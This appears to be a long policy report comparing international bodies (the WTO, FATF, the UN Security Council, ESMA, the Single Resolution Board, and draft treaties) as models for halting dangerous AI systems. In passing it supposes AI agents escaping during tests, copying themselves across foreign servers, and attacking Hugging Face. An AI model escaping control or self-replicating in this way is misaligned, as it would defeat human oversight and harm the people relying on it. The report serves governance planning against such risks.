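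The United States complained to the WTO in January 1996 about the EU's ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle, and Canada followed. A panel ruled against the EU in 1997. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the result but rejected part of the reasoning. The panel had held that a rule "based on" a standard must conform to it, and the Appellate Body objected that this would turn advisory standards into binding ones. The EU could aim for a higher level of protection than Codex did, but it lost because it had no adequate risk assessment to support the ban. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not examine the risk from residues in the meat.

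The EU did not comply by the May 1999 deadline. That July, three and a half years after the American complaint, arbitrators calculated how much trade the ban was costing the two countries, and the WTO authorized the United States to retaliate by $116.8 million a year and Canada by 11.3 million Canadian dollars a year. The United States imposed 100 percent duties on selected European goods, including Roquefort cheese and truffles, whose producers had nothing to do with the dispute.

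The EU kept its ban. The American retaliation came to less than 0.1 percent of the EU's exports to the United States that year, and many European consumers strongly opposed hormone-treated meat. In 2003 the EU made the ban permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five while it looked for more evidence. In 2009 it agreed to admit more hormone-free American beef without duty, and the United States ended its retaliation in 2011. Both the permanent and provisional bans remain in force.

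WTO rules limit retaliation to roughly the value of the trade the complaining country has lost. This protects states' freedom to decide, because a rich member can keep a policy its voters care about and accept retaliation of a predictable size. The same limit would work poorly for dangerous AI models, because lost trade doesn't measure the harm they could cause.

Codex is a technical body, but once its standards acquired legal weight, countries had a commercial reason to fight over its votes. In 2012 its members approved limits for ractopamine, another drug that makes livestock grow faster, by 69 votes to 67.

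### What could exert the same pressure on AI developers

An AI agreement that copied the food clause could not use the autumn 2026 declarations as its standard, because they contain no thresholds that a panel could judge a model against.

The clause would also need to change direction, because an exact copy would discipline governments that restrict models too much but not those that let developers do as they please. It would help cautious governments in one way, since a country that blocked a model for failing an agreed test could presume it was acting lawfully. If the United States had joined such an agreement, it would have had no legal basis for answering an EU withdrawal order with tariffs. Enforcing that would be harder, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that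 loses a case can therefore stall it by appealing.

FATF's method requires control over something that the target cannot easily do without. Banks everywhere need access to dollars and euros, and FATF's leading members control that access. For AI, the two most plausible equivalents are advanced chips and paying customers.

Restricting chip supplies is an effective way to put pressure on most countries. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. But cutting off supply would only slow work on a developer's next model, not stop one that already runs on chips the developer owns. The United States already uses chip restrictions against China, but nobody can readily use them against the United States, since Taiwan relies on American military support and ASML's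 machines contain American parts.

Restricting access to customers would work better against American developers. The EU can already close its own market to a model. If Canada, Australia, Singapore and other signatories of the September Call for Control acted with it, a developer that refused an order would lose much more revenue. Private companies might add to the pressure, as banks do for FATF. Insurers could charge more to cover a hospital that used a model from a listed developer, and cloud companies could refuse to host the model. Neither these measures nor an EU sales ban would affect a model that a developer uses only internally.

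A list could name countries or developers, and the choice affects who could assess compliance. Government testing centers such as Britain's AI Security Institute could lend experts for FATF-style reviews of countries. The reviewers would check whether a government requires incident reports, whether an official has authority to stop a model, and how long a stop takes in a drill. Grading law and practice separately, as FATF does, would help because a country could have a shutdown law but be unable to apply it in time.

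Reviews like FATF's could push governments to prepare for an AI emergency but would be too slow to use in one. FATF (2022) planned its current round of reviews as a six-year cycle. Even in the 16 months between a bad report and a listing, a developer could replace a model several times. A list of developers would require much faster tests of individual models, and reviewers would need the kind of access to models that companies now grant voluntarily or under EU law.

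FATF's record suggests that a worldwide body working by consensus would not list the United States or China. Both would probably demand membership, and either could then block its own listing. A coalition of customer countries could avoid this by acting without them. FATF also began as a small group and later put pressure on countries outside it. But its founders included the United States and most large financial centers, whereas a coalition on AI would be trying to influence the two countries where most frontier developers are based.

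Those countries could also retaliate. In the hormones dispute, arbitrators had limited retaliation to a set amount, so the EU knew what defying the ruling would cost. President Trump named no limit when he threatened the EU over its Google fine. A government deciding whether to exclude an American model would have to weigh the model's danger against possible tariffs on all its country's exports. Small states would find it hard to risk those tariffs without support from the EU or another large market.

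## The UN Security Council: binding decisions within days, subject to a veto

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member with a single vote, sometimes within days of a crisis, whereas FATF usually takes more than a year to list a country. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. The UN Charter allows the Council to act against a dangerous AI model. But any permanent member can veto a measure, including the United States and China, which host most frontier developers.

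### What the Charter already allows

Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Before the Council can use its emergency powers, it must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications. Articles 39 and 41 are both in Chapter VII of the Charter (United Nations, *Chapter VII*).

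States accepted these articles when they joined the UN, so the Council needs no new treaty to use them on AI. The UN Charter normally bars the organization from intervening in a country's domestic affairs, but Article 2(7) makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. World Trade Organization rules also exempt action a state takes to meet its Charter duties to maintain peace. A government that blocked an American AI model on the Council's orders would therefore have a good defense in a trade dispute.

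The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council decides whether one exists mostly on political grounds. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), from the research group Security Council Report, notes that in 2014 the Council found the Ebola outbreak in West Africa to be such a threat. An AI system attacking hospitals or power grids in several countries would fit the term at least as well. Article 41 mentions "other means of communication", which some lawyers read as covering digital networks. The Council could probably require every state to stop companies on its territory from hosting a named model or selling it computing power.

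A Security Council decision would bind states, not the developer. The Council could require the United States to stop a company, but US officials would have to carry out the order under US law.

States must obey when the Council "decides" something under Chapter VII, but usually not when it "calls upon" them. The Council's 2014 Ebola resolution called on governments to lift general travel restrictions. About six months later, nearly a third of states still restricted travelers from the worst-affected countries.

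Before ordering sanctions, the Council can use Article 40 to call on the parties to take provisional steps, similar to interim measures, that do not prejudge their rights. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* lists ceasefires and troop withdrawals as typical examples. Asking a government to have an AI model paused while experts examine it would be a new use of the article.

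### How fast the Council has acted

| Event | Binding decision | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Resolution 661, trade embargo on Iraq | 4 |
| Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | Resolution 1373, duties on all states to suppress terrorism | 17 |
| North Korea's first nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Resolution 1718, sanctions on North Korea | 5 |

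The targets of these decisions had no veto. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Council voted on a resolution the next day, and Russia vetoed it.

The Council can also meet quickly without deciding anything. In September 2024 it discussed the exploding communication devices in Lebanon two days after the second wave of blasts. A cyberattack hit Georgia in October 2019, but Georgia did not write to the Council until February 2020, and members discussed the attack behind closed doors that March. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States then blamed Russian military intelligence, Russia denied it, and the discussion had no formal outcome.

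Uncertainty about who is responsible could delay an AI case in the same way. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, points out that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors. While Hugging Face was still looking for the source of the July 2026 intrusion, the Council would not have known which government to address.

### Resolution 1373: a treaty's rules without the treaty

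In Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, the Council used Chapter VII to make all states pass laws against terrorism. The resolution (UN Security Council, *2001 Security Council Resolution 1373 on Threats to International Peace and Security*, 2001, reproduced by the Centre for International Law) requires every state to suppress the financing of terrorism and make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts. States must also deny terrorists refuge and freeze their assets without delay. The resolution has no end date and is not limited to one country or group.

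Many of the resolution's rules on financing came from a 1999 treaty that needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had four by September 2001. The United States, which drafted the resolution, had not ratified the treaty. The Council made much of the treaty binding on all 189 UN members with one unanimous vote.

The resolution also created a monitoring committee and asked states to report to it within 90 days (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution*, 2001). Every UN member eventually sent at least one report, and many passed new laws, but a report does not show that a government enforces its laws. The resolution did not define terrorism, and human rights groups complained that some governments used it to justify broad laws against their opponents. An AI resolution that required states to punish "dangerous" uses of AI without defining them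 would carry a similar risk.

### Resolution 1540 and the charge of legislating

The Council later used the same method against private access to weapons of mass destruction. Existing treaties mainly restricted governments. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to helping other countries obtain nuclear technology, and on 28 April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires states to outlaw attempts by private actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure dangerous materials and control their export.

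This took longer than Resolution 1373. President George W. Bush had proposed such a resolution seven months earlier, and the permanent members negotiated among themselves before showing a draft to the rest of the Council.

States were also slow to carry out the resolution. Their first reports were due within six months, but two years after the vote, 62 of the 191 members had not submitted one. By 2022, about 185 of 193 had reported. In its 2016 review, the committee that monitors the resolution still found gaps, including in the protection of biological materials. The committee records which laws each country has and helps match governments that need assistance with those that offer it, but it cannot penalize a state.

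During the drafting, India, Pakistan and others objected that the Council was acting as a world legislature. They argued that 15 governments were writing permanent rules for every state without the consent a treaty would require, and that five of those governments could block any later change. Supporters replied that the danger was too urgent for a treaty negotiation and that the text left each state to choose its own laws.

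The legal objection has weakened somewhat, because nearly all states have since cooperated and the Council imposed similar duties in 2014 to stop people from traveling abroad to join terrorist groups. The political objection remains, and in a 2024 debate on cyber threats Egypt warned the Council against acting as "a legislative body", according to Security Council Report.

Morocco suggested in September 2025 that the Council consider an approach like Resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of private actors and terrorist groups. Such a resolution could require every state to make developers report serious incidents and to give an official the power to stop a model. It would bind the most important state even if that state stayed out of an ordinary treaty.

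But an AI resolution would need to define "private actor" carefully. Resolution 1540 uses the term for people and organizations acting without the lawful authority of any state, which might not include a developer operating legally at home. The resolution also requires states to secure dangerous materials, including those held by legitimate companies. The closest AI equivalent would be to require states to make developers protect their models' weights from theft.

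### How a UN list reaches a bank or a company

A sanctions list can take effect within days because many countries already have laws for applying it, whereas parliaments can take years to pass new laws. In 1999 the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan. It later extended the freeze to Osama bin Laden and his associates.

A government proposes a name for the list, and a committee of all 15 Council members adds it if no other member objects in time. Each state then has to apply the freeze in its own law. The EU does so by regulation, while in some countries a UN listing takes effect automatically. Banks that ignore the freeze face national penalties. FATF also grades countries on how quickly they apply UN freezes, so a slow government risks a worse review.

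The same method could reach an AI company's customers, cloud suppliers and banks in many countries at once. It could also harm a company that had done nothing wrong.

### Kadi: eleven years on a list

The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on 17 October 2001 on suspicion of funding al-Qaeda, which he denied. Two days later the European Commission added his name to an EU regulation, which froze his assets in the EU. He was not shown the evidence against him or given a hearing.

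Kadi sued in the EU courts and lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure that merely carried out a Security Council decision. The Court of Justice disagreed on 3 September 2008. It left the Council's resolution alone but annulled the EU regulation as it applied to Kadi. The court held that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when the Council left it no choice about whom to list. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective review by a court and to property.

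The judges accepted that authorities need not warn a suspect before freezing his money, since a warning would give him time to move it. But the authorities must give him their reasons when they freeze the money or as soon as possible afterwards. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept him on its list. He sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013, finding that no evidence supported the allegations against him. The UN committee had already removed him in October 2012, almost 11 years after listing him.

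Partly because of such cases, the Council created an independent ombudsperson in December 2009. A listed person can petition the ombudsperson, who gathers information and reports to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Most completed petitions have ended in removal. The ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so a company on a new AI list would have no such protection unless the Council provided it.

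### Due process in an emergency order against a developer

*Kadi* would allow an emergency order to be issued before a full hearing. But the argument for surprise is weaker for AI, because a developer cannot hide a running service as easily as a suspect can move money. Unless someone might copy the weights, the Council could usually give the developer a few hours to respond first.

The reasons and evidence for an order would have to follow it quickly. If the Council issued an order with as little explanation as the US government gave Anthropic in June, and the EU copied it into a regulation, the company subject to it would have a strong case in the EU courts. A government holding secret intelligence would have to decide how much to disclose.

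The ombudsperson's procedure is also too slow to copy for AI. A review often takes six months or more, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. An order against an AI developer would need a reviewer with technical staff, access to secret evidence and a deadline of days or weeks.

In the United States, a Council order would need a basis in national law. The UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the president apply Article 41 measures by restricting economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals. The act would be a firmer basis for cutting off foreign users than the export rules behind the June order. But it does not require the president to apply the measures, and it is less clearly suited to stopping purely domestic use.

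### What the Council has done about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and further meetings in December 2024 and September 2025. Up to March 2026, its only formal text devoted to technology was a presidential statement of October 2024 on scientific developments. Such statements need consensus and, unlike Chapter VII decisions, do not impose duties. According to Security Council Report, negotiators removed a commitment to "anticipate" the effects of new science, along with references to expert advice. In December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, but none of the other 11 members signed it.

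On 23 September 2026, France chaired the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable models, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France argued these risks fall within the Council's remit because AI spreads expertise that could aid cyber, biological and chemical attacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards and fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

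The permanent members disagreed about what should follow. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Russia said each state should decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026, a Chinese-language news report). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*).

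The Council agreed slightly more on terrorism. On 11 September 2026 it adopted a presidential statement expressing deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the talks before the statement were tense, partly because of the wording on technology. On 24 November the Council met again to discuss AI and drones in war. By early December it had made no binding decision about a frontier model or its developer.

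The Council also lacks its own source of technical evidence. The Center on International Cooperation found that the Council has no structured access to AI expertise and has done little to define when AI would count as a threat to the peace. The permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body for this. Security Council Report instead recommends an informal expert group, which interested members could start without a vote. The group could not order anything, but it could save days in a crisis by working out beforehand what evidence the Council would need.

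### When the United States and China might both agree

A binding decision needs nine votes and no vote against from a permanent member, though a permanent member can abstain without blocking it. A permanent member may vote on Chapter VII measures even when its own conduct is the issue, so the United States could veto an order about an American developer, and China could veto one about a Chinese developer. Britain and France, which host Google DeepMind and Mistral respectively, have the same power. Since 2022, the General Assembly has held a debate after a veto, but it cannot override the veto.

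The Council would therefore add little for a model that runs only on an American company's servers. If the US government wanted the model stopped, it could act alone, as it did in June, and otherwise it would veto the resolution.

The Council would be more useful against a model whose copies are spread across many countries. Suppose criminals stole a model's weights and ran them on rented servers in a dozen countries, or an escaped agent did the same with copies of itself. An order from Washington or Brussels would stop only some of the copies, whereas a Council decision would oblige every state to find and shut down those on its territory. Some states would be slow, as they were with Resolution 1540, but cloud companies in the main markets could act within hours.

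The United States and China would also be more likely to agree in such a case, because both could be victims and neither would give up control of its own industry. Both voted for Resolutions 1373 and 1540, which were aimed largely at private groups. China has urged the Council to treat the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks as a priority. A developer in a country without a veto could also become a common target, as North Korea did after its nuclear test.

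Agreement would be harder if the dangerous copies came from a model whose weights a Chinese company had published. China used the September meeting to promote open-source AI, so it might see an order against those copies as an attack on its companies. Washington might likewise suspect an attack on American companies if China proposed action against a stolen American model.

The Council can be slow even when its members share an interest. It passed its first COVID-19 resolution on 1 July 2020, five months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency, partly because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the WHO. The two countries' cooperation on North Korea also broke down, and in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions.

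The veto can also keep an order in force too long. If a resolution has no end date, it lasts until the Council votes to end it, and one permanent member can block that vote. A rival government with a veto could keep a competitor's model off the market after the developer had fixed the problem. An emergency order should therefore expire after a few weeks unless the Council votes to renew it.

The Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear program shows that permanent members can agree in advance to give up a later veto. It lifted UN sanctions but allowed any party to the nuclear deal to report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia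 and China disputed that this was lawful.

A Security Council resolution could require states to suspend an AI model briefly once agreed experts had made a specified finding, unless the Council voted otherwise. The United States and China would have to accept this before they knew whose model it would affect. The permanent members accepted a similar rule in 2015, but it applied to Iran, not to their own companies. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. American consent therefore looks unlikely unless the rule is limited to stolen or escaped models.

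## EU financial bodies that can give orders to private firms

EU governments have let two financial bodies issue emergency orders that no single state can block, unlike binding Security Council decisions, which any permanent member can veto. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can restrict short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) can cancel the owners' shares in a failing bank and sell the bank overnight. These bodies are among the closest working precedents for an international body that could order a developer to withdraw a model.

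### Emergency limits on short selling

A short seller usually borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. In a panic, many such sales at once can push prices down further. Regulation 236/2012 lets national regulators restrict short selling in their own markets, and Article 28 lets ESMA act for the whole EU. ESMA can make traders report their net short positions, the amount by which their bets on a fall exceed their bets on a rise. It can also ban short sales or attach conditions to them.

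ESMA can use these powers only if two conditions hold:

- The measure addresses a cross-border danger, either to the proper working of financial markets or to the stability of all or part of the EU's financial system.
- National regulators have done nothing about the threat, or not enough.

ESMA must also consider whether the measure would harm the markets more than it helps. It consults the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the financial system as a whole, and gives national regulators at least 24 hours' notice unless there is no time. The order takes effect when ESMA publishes it with its reasons and evidence, or at a later time that ESMA sets. It overrides earlier national measures and lapses after three months unless ESMA repeats these steps to renew it. Neither the US order against Anthropic nor the European Commission's emergency rule for AI has such a time limit.

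### The British challenge and the Meroni doctrine

Britain, which had Europe's largest financial center, sued in May 2012 to have Article 28 annulled. It argued that the article gave an agency too much political discretion and rested on the wrong part of the EU treaties.

The argument about discretion goes back to a 1958 judgment in a case brought by Meroni, an Italian steelmaker. Meroni had contested a levy set by two Brussels bodies that ran a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The European Coal and Steel Community's executive had given them this task, and the court ruled that the executive had delegated too much power. Under the resulting Meroni doctrine, an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but it may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making economic policy. That would shift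 responsibility for the policy to a body that was never meant to have it.

The Court of Justice rejected Britain's challenge on 22 January 2014. *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014) lists the limits that led the court to uphold Article 28, including the two conditions, the duty to consult and the three-month review. The Commission can also define in more detail what counts as a threat. The court concluded that ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated" and open to review by judges.

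The court's adviser, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, had urged it to annul the power, as FOW's *UK loses EU case on short selling ban* reported. He thought the EU needed to base the power on a different treaty article, one that requires unanimity, which would have given Britain a veto. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?*, a paper on the judgment, criticizes the court for its brevity and for not fully answering Jääskinen's arguments.

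The trigger for ESMA's power is less precise than "precisely delineated" suggests, since a threat to orderly markets could describe many bad weeks on the stock exchange. The power itself is much narrower, because ESMA can restrict only one kind of trading, for three months at a time, when national regulators have not done enough. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) notes that the court had to stress these limits to reach its result. An AI body would have a similar problem, because nobody can yet define a dangerous model precisely. A court would be more likely to accept a vague trigger if the resulting order were brief and limited.

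### The decision of 16 March 2020

European stock markets lost about 30 percent of their value in the weeks after 20 February 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 13 March, Spain banned short sales of 69 shares and Italy banned short sales of 85, but the rule they used allowed a ban to last only one trading day.

On 16 March ESMA (2020) lowered the threshold at which traders must report a net short position from 0.2 to 0.1 percent of a company's share capital. It used its reporting power under Article 28(1)(a) but did not use its power under Article 28(1)(b) to ban short selling. The decision came 25 days after markets began to fall and four days after the price drops that led to the Spanish and Italian bans. It took effect immediately and covered holders in any country, because the shares traded on EU markets.

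ESMA called the decision a preliminary step to help regulators judge whether to do more. Within days, six member states, including France, Italy and Spain, imposed longer bans of their own. ESMA was still renewing its measure in December 2020, and the Commission later made the 0.1 percent threshold permanent. An expiry date forces a new decision but doesn't guarantee that the measure will end.

An AI body could also start with a quick order for information. When Hugging Face reported in July 2026 that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it, a body with a power like the one in Article 28(1)(a) could have ordered every frontier developer to search its logs for contact with Hugging Face's systems. Developers would have had less reason to resist such an order than an order to stop a model.

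### Who decides that a bank must close

The SRB has a far more drastic power called "resolution", an orderly takeover of a bank in which shareholders and certain creditors bear the losses. During the 2008 crisis, European governments spent public money to save banks because an ordinary insolvency would have cut off deposits and payments. A 2014 regulation set up the SRB to carry out resolution. The SRB covers the large banks of the euro area and of other EU countries that have joined the system.

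General Court of the European Union's *Algebris (UK) and Anchorage Capital Group v Commission* (2022) sets out the three conditions for resolution:

1. The bank is failing or likely to fail. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the large banks, normally decides this after consulting the SRB.
2. No private solution or step by supervisors would prevent the failure in time.
3. Resolution is necessary in the public interest, for example to keep payments running, and ordinary insolvency would not serve that interest as well.

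In October 2013, lawyers for the Council, where national ministers meet, warned that some of the planned powers of the Single Resolution Board (SRB) were too discretionary for an agency under the Meroni doctrine. The final law therefore gives the Commission 24 hours to endorse or object to any resolution scheme the SRB writes and adopts. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission can also ask the Council to object on public-interest grounds. The SRB needs no one's endorsement to decide against rescuing a bank, as the Court of Justice has confirmed.

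### Banco Popular, hour by hour

Banco Popular was Spain's sixth-largest banking group, with €147 billion in assets. It lost almost €3.5 billion in 2016, and customers began to withdraw deposits. The authorities had been preparing for more than a month when the bank failed. The ECB called a crisis meeting on 2 May 2017, and the SRB warned the Commission that day that it might have to act. On 23 May the SRB hired the accounting firm Deloitte to value the bank. On 3 June, three days before the formal finding that the bank was failing, the SRB told the Spanish resolution authority, FROB, to look for a buyer. Two Spanish banks, Santander and BBVA, signed confidentiality agreements and gained access to Banco Popular's data.

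On 5 June 2017, Banco Popular Español asked Spain's central bank twice for emergency loans and received only part of the money. According to the ECB's *‘Failing or Likely to Fail’ Assessment of Banco Popular Español* (2017), the bank could no longer be sure of paying what it owed on 7 June.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June, hours not published | The ECB finds that the bank is failing or likely to fail. The bank's own board tells the ECB it is likely to fail. BBVA drops out. Deloitte estimates the bank's value at minus €2 billion, within a range from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion. |
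| 6:59 p.m. | The Commission receives a draft of the resolution scheme. |
| Midnight | The deadline for bids passes. |
| 7 June, 12:33 a.m. | The Commission receives another draft. |
| 3:12 a.m. | Santander offers €1 for the bank. |
| 5:13 a.m. | The SRB sends the adopted scheme to the Commission. |
| 6:30 a.m. | The Commission endorses the scheme, which takes effect that day. |
| 7:00 a.m. | Markets open. |
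| During 7 June | FROB carries out the scheme and transfers the bank to Santander. |

The binding decision came 36 days after the first crisis meeting, at most 31 hours after the ECB's finding, and a little over three hours after the only bid.

The SRB addressed its order to FROB, which had the power under Spanish law to override the owners. The Single Resolution Board (2017) told FROB to cancel all the bank's shares, convert its riskiest bonds into new shares and cancel those too. FROB then had to convert a safer class of junior debt into shares and sell them to Santander for €1. Investors lost shares and bonds with a face value of about €4.1 billion. Depositors lost nothing, and the bank kept operating as part of Santander. If FROB had refused, the SRB could have given orders to the bank directly.

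### Seven years of court challenges

More than 40 large shareholders, along with holders of junior bonds, filed claims arguing that the bank had not necessarily been about to collapse, according to FX Empire. The board had undermined that argument by telling the ECB that the bank was likely to fail.

Two investment firms, Algebris and Anchorage, made a stronger argument. They said the Commission had merely rubber-stamped the SRB's choice and so had delegated its discretion unlawfully. The Commission had approved the scheme in 77 minutes, and its decision gave its reasons for agreeing in two sentences. In June 2022 the General Court accepted that a rubber stamp would have broken the Meroni doctrine, but found that the Commission had done more than that. Commission staff had attended SRB meetings since May, helped to write the scheme and seen two drafts that night. The court checked the SRB's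 complex economic judgments only for clear errors. It dismissed five actions that day.

The Court of Justice rejected a further appeal by the shareholder Aeris Invest in October 2024, more than seven years after the sale. Investors were entitled to compensation if they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. The SRB decided in March 2020 that they would not have, and the General Court upheld that decision in November 2023, as Agence Europe reported.

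If the SRB had been wrong, these courts could have awarded the shareholders money but could hardly have returned the bank, because Santander had absorbed it in 2018.

### Whether AI developers could face orders as quickly

The SRB could decide overnight because it already had most of the information it needed. Banks report to their supervisors constantly, and the SRB can order a bank to supply anything else. No regulator receives comparable data on frontier models, and even the European Commission has only recently begun to demand documents from developers. Developers could regularly report which models they are running, including in internal tests, who has access to them, and which hospitals or power companies depend on them. These reports would save time in the first hours of an emergency. They would not settle how dangerous a model is, whereas the ECB could judge Banco Popular's condition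 by comparing its cash with the bills due the next day.

Advance planning also helped, although Banco Popular failed in a different way than the SRB had expected. In the resolution plan it adopted in December 2016, the SRB assumed that losses would use up the bank's capital and proposed to rebuild it by converting debt into shares. Instead the bank ran out of cash the following June. Converting debt might not have fixed that quickly enough, so the SRB sold the bank. But in the plan the SRB had already identified the services that had to continue and concluded that ordinary insolvency would do too much damage, and it used that work as its starting point.

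A plan for an AI developer would similarly need to cover several kinds of emergency, such as stolen weights, a serious jailbreak and an agent that escapes during a test. It would include steps for cutting off only some users, and for moving essential customers to an older model or a competitor's. Regular drills would show whether the plan works. A drill could have revealed, months before the US order of June 2026, that Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

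Preparation has to stay secret, however. On 31 May 2017 Reuters reported that a senior EU bank official had warned that Banco Popular might have to close. The SRB disputed the story, but the ECB later singled out the deposits the bank lost from that day on. A leak about a planned AI order could likewise make matters worse, for example if users rushed to exploit a weakness in a model before it was taken offline.

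Banco Popular met a legal test that was hard to dispute, because EU law treats a bank as failing if it will soon be unable to pay its debts. The ECB applied the test, and a different body decided how to respond. For AI, a measurable trigger, such as an agent's unauthorized entry into an outside system, could justify a short pause. It would be a weak basis for permanently withdrawing a model, since the intrusion might come from one badly designed test. The Meroni doctrine suggests a sensible division: technical experts could order a brief pause under strict criteria, but a politically accountable institution would have to approve anything longer.

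Of these conditions, AI most clearly lacks a national authority that must carry out the order. FROB had to obey the SRB and had the legal power to transfer the bank. No US law requires a federal agency to carry out an international body's order against an AI developer.

Reviewing orders after they take effect would work better for AI than for banks in one respect, because a developer can switch a model back on, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a judgment after five or seven years would come far too late to save a model's business, so an AI body might also need a fund to compensate developers for mistaken orders. The test used for Banco Popular's investors would not suit a healthy company, because it assumes the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

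A company's financial health also affects how hard its government would fight an order. By June 2017 Banco Popular was close to worthless, and its sale spared Spain the cost of a disorderly collapse. A frontier model, by contrast, may be its developer's most valuable product when someone finds it dangerous. The developer's home government would give up tax revenue and a strategic advantage by accepting the order, and might doubt that the danger was real.

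### Whether this needs a political union

ESMA and the SRB both depend on the rest of the EU, which is the strongest reason to doubt that a worldwide body could copy them. Member states share a parliament that helped write the rules and courts whose judgments they accept. The SRB can also rely on national authorities to obey it. Even so, EU lawyers would not let an agency close a bank on its own judgment. A worldwide AI body would have no equivalent of the Commission to take responsibility for its choices.

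EU governments also kept some protection. FROB represents Spain on the SRB, so the state whose bank was affected took part in the decision. The Council has the power to object to a scheme, partly because a bank's closure can affect national budgets. A state can also leave the EU, as Britain did six years after losing its case over Article 28 in 2014. The British version of *Regulation (EU) No 236/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) no longer includes that article.

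The objection is convincing about the power to give orders, but much less convincing about preparation. For the largest international banks, authorities from several countries already meet in crisis management groups, where they compare resolution plans and agree how to share information. Each country keeps its own legal powers. Governments could set up similar groups for frontier developers without a new treaty, and the developer's home government would issue any order. Such a group might save days when that government wanted to act but lacked information or a plan, though it could not stop a model that the government wanted to keep running.

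## Proposed treaties that would let an international body halt AI development

Since 2023, AI safety researchers have proposed treaties that would go much further than crisis groups of national authorities. The treaties would require states to stop dangerous AI development, in some versions when an international body orders it. None is in force. Most of the proposals focus on training new models and include few measures for dealing with a dangerous model already in use.

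### Four designs

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out 15 draft articles meant to delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, less than many models used in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need prior approval.

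The draft also bans research that makes training more efficient, because a cap on computing power would otherwise weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over two years, a training run at the 10^24 limit could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 operations today.

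Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a less restrictive Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train large models unless government AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. The proposal is unclear about the burden of proof. It first requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but then requires a pause only if they determine that it does. The difference is large because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Few large models would meet the first requirement if it were read strictly.

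Two older proposals influenced the debate. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a short treaty with a ban at 10^24 operations and regulation from 10^21. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified ones.

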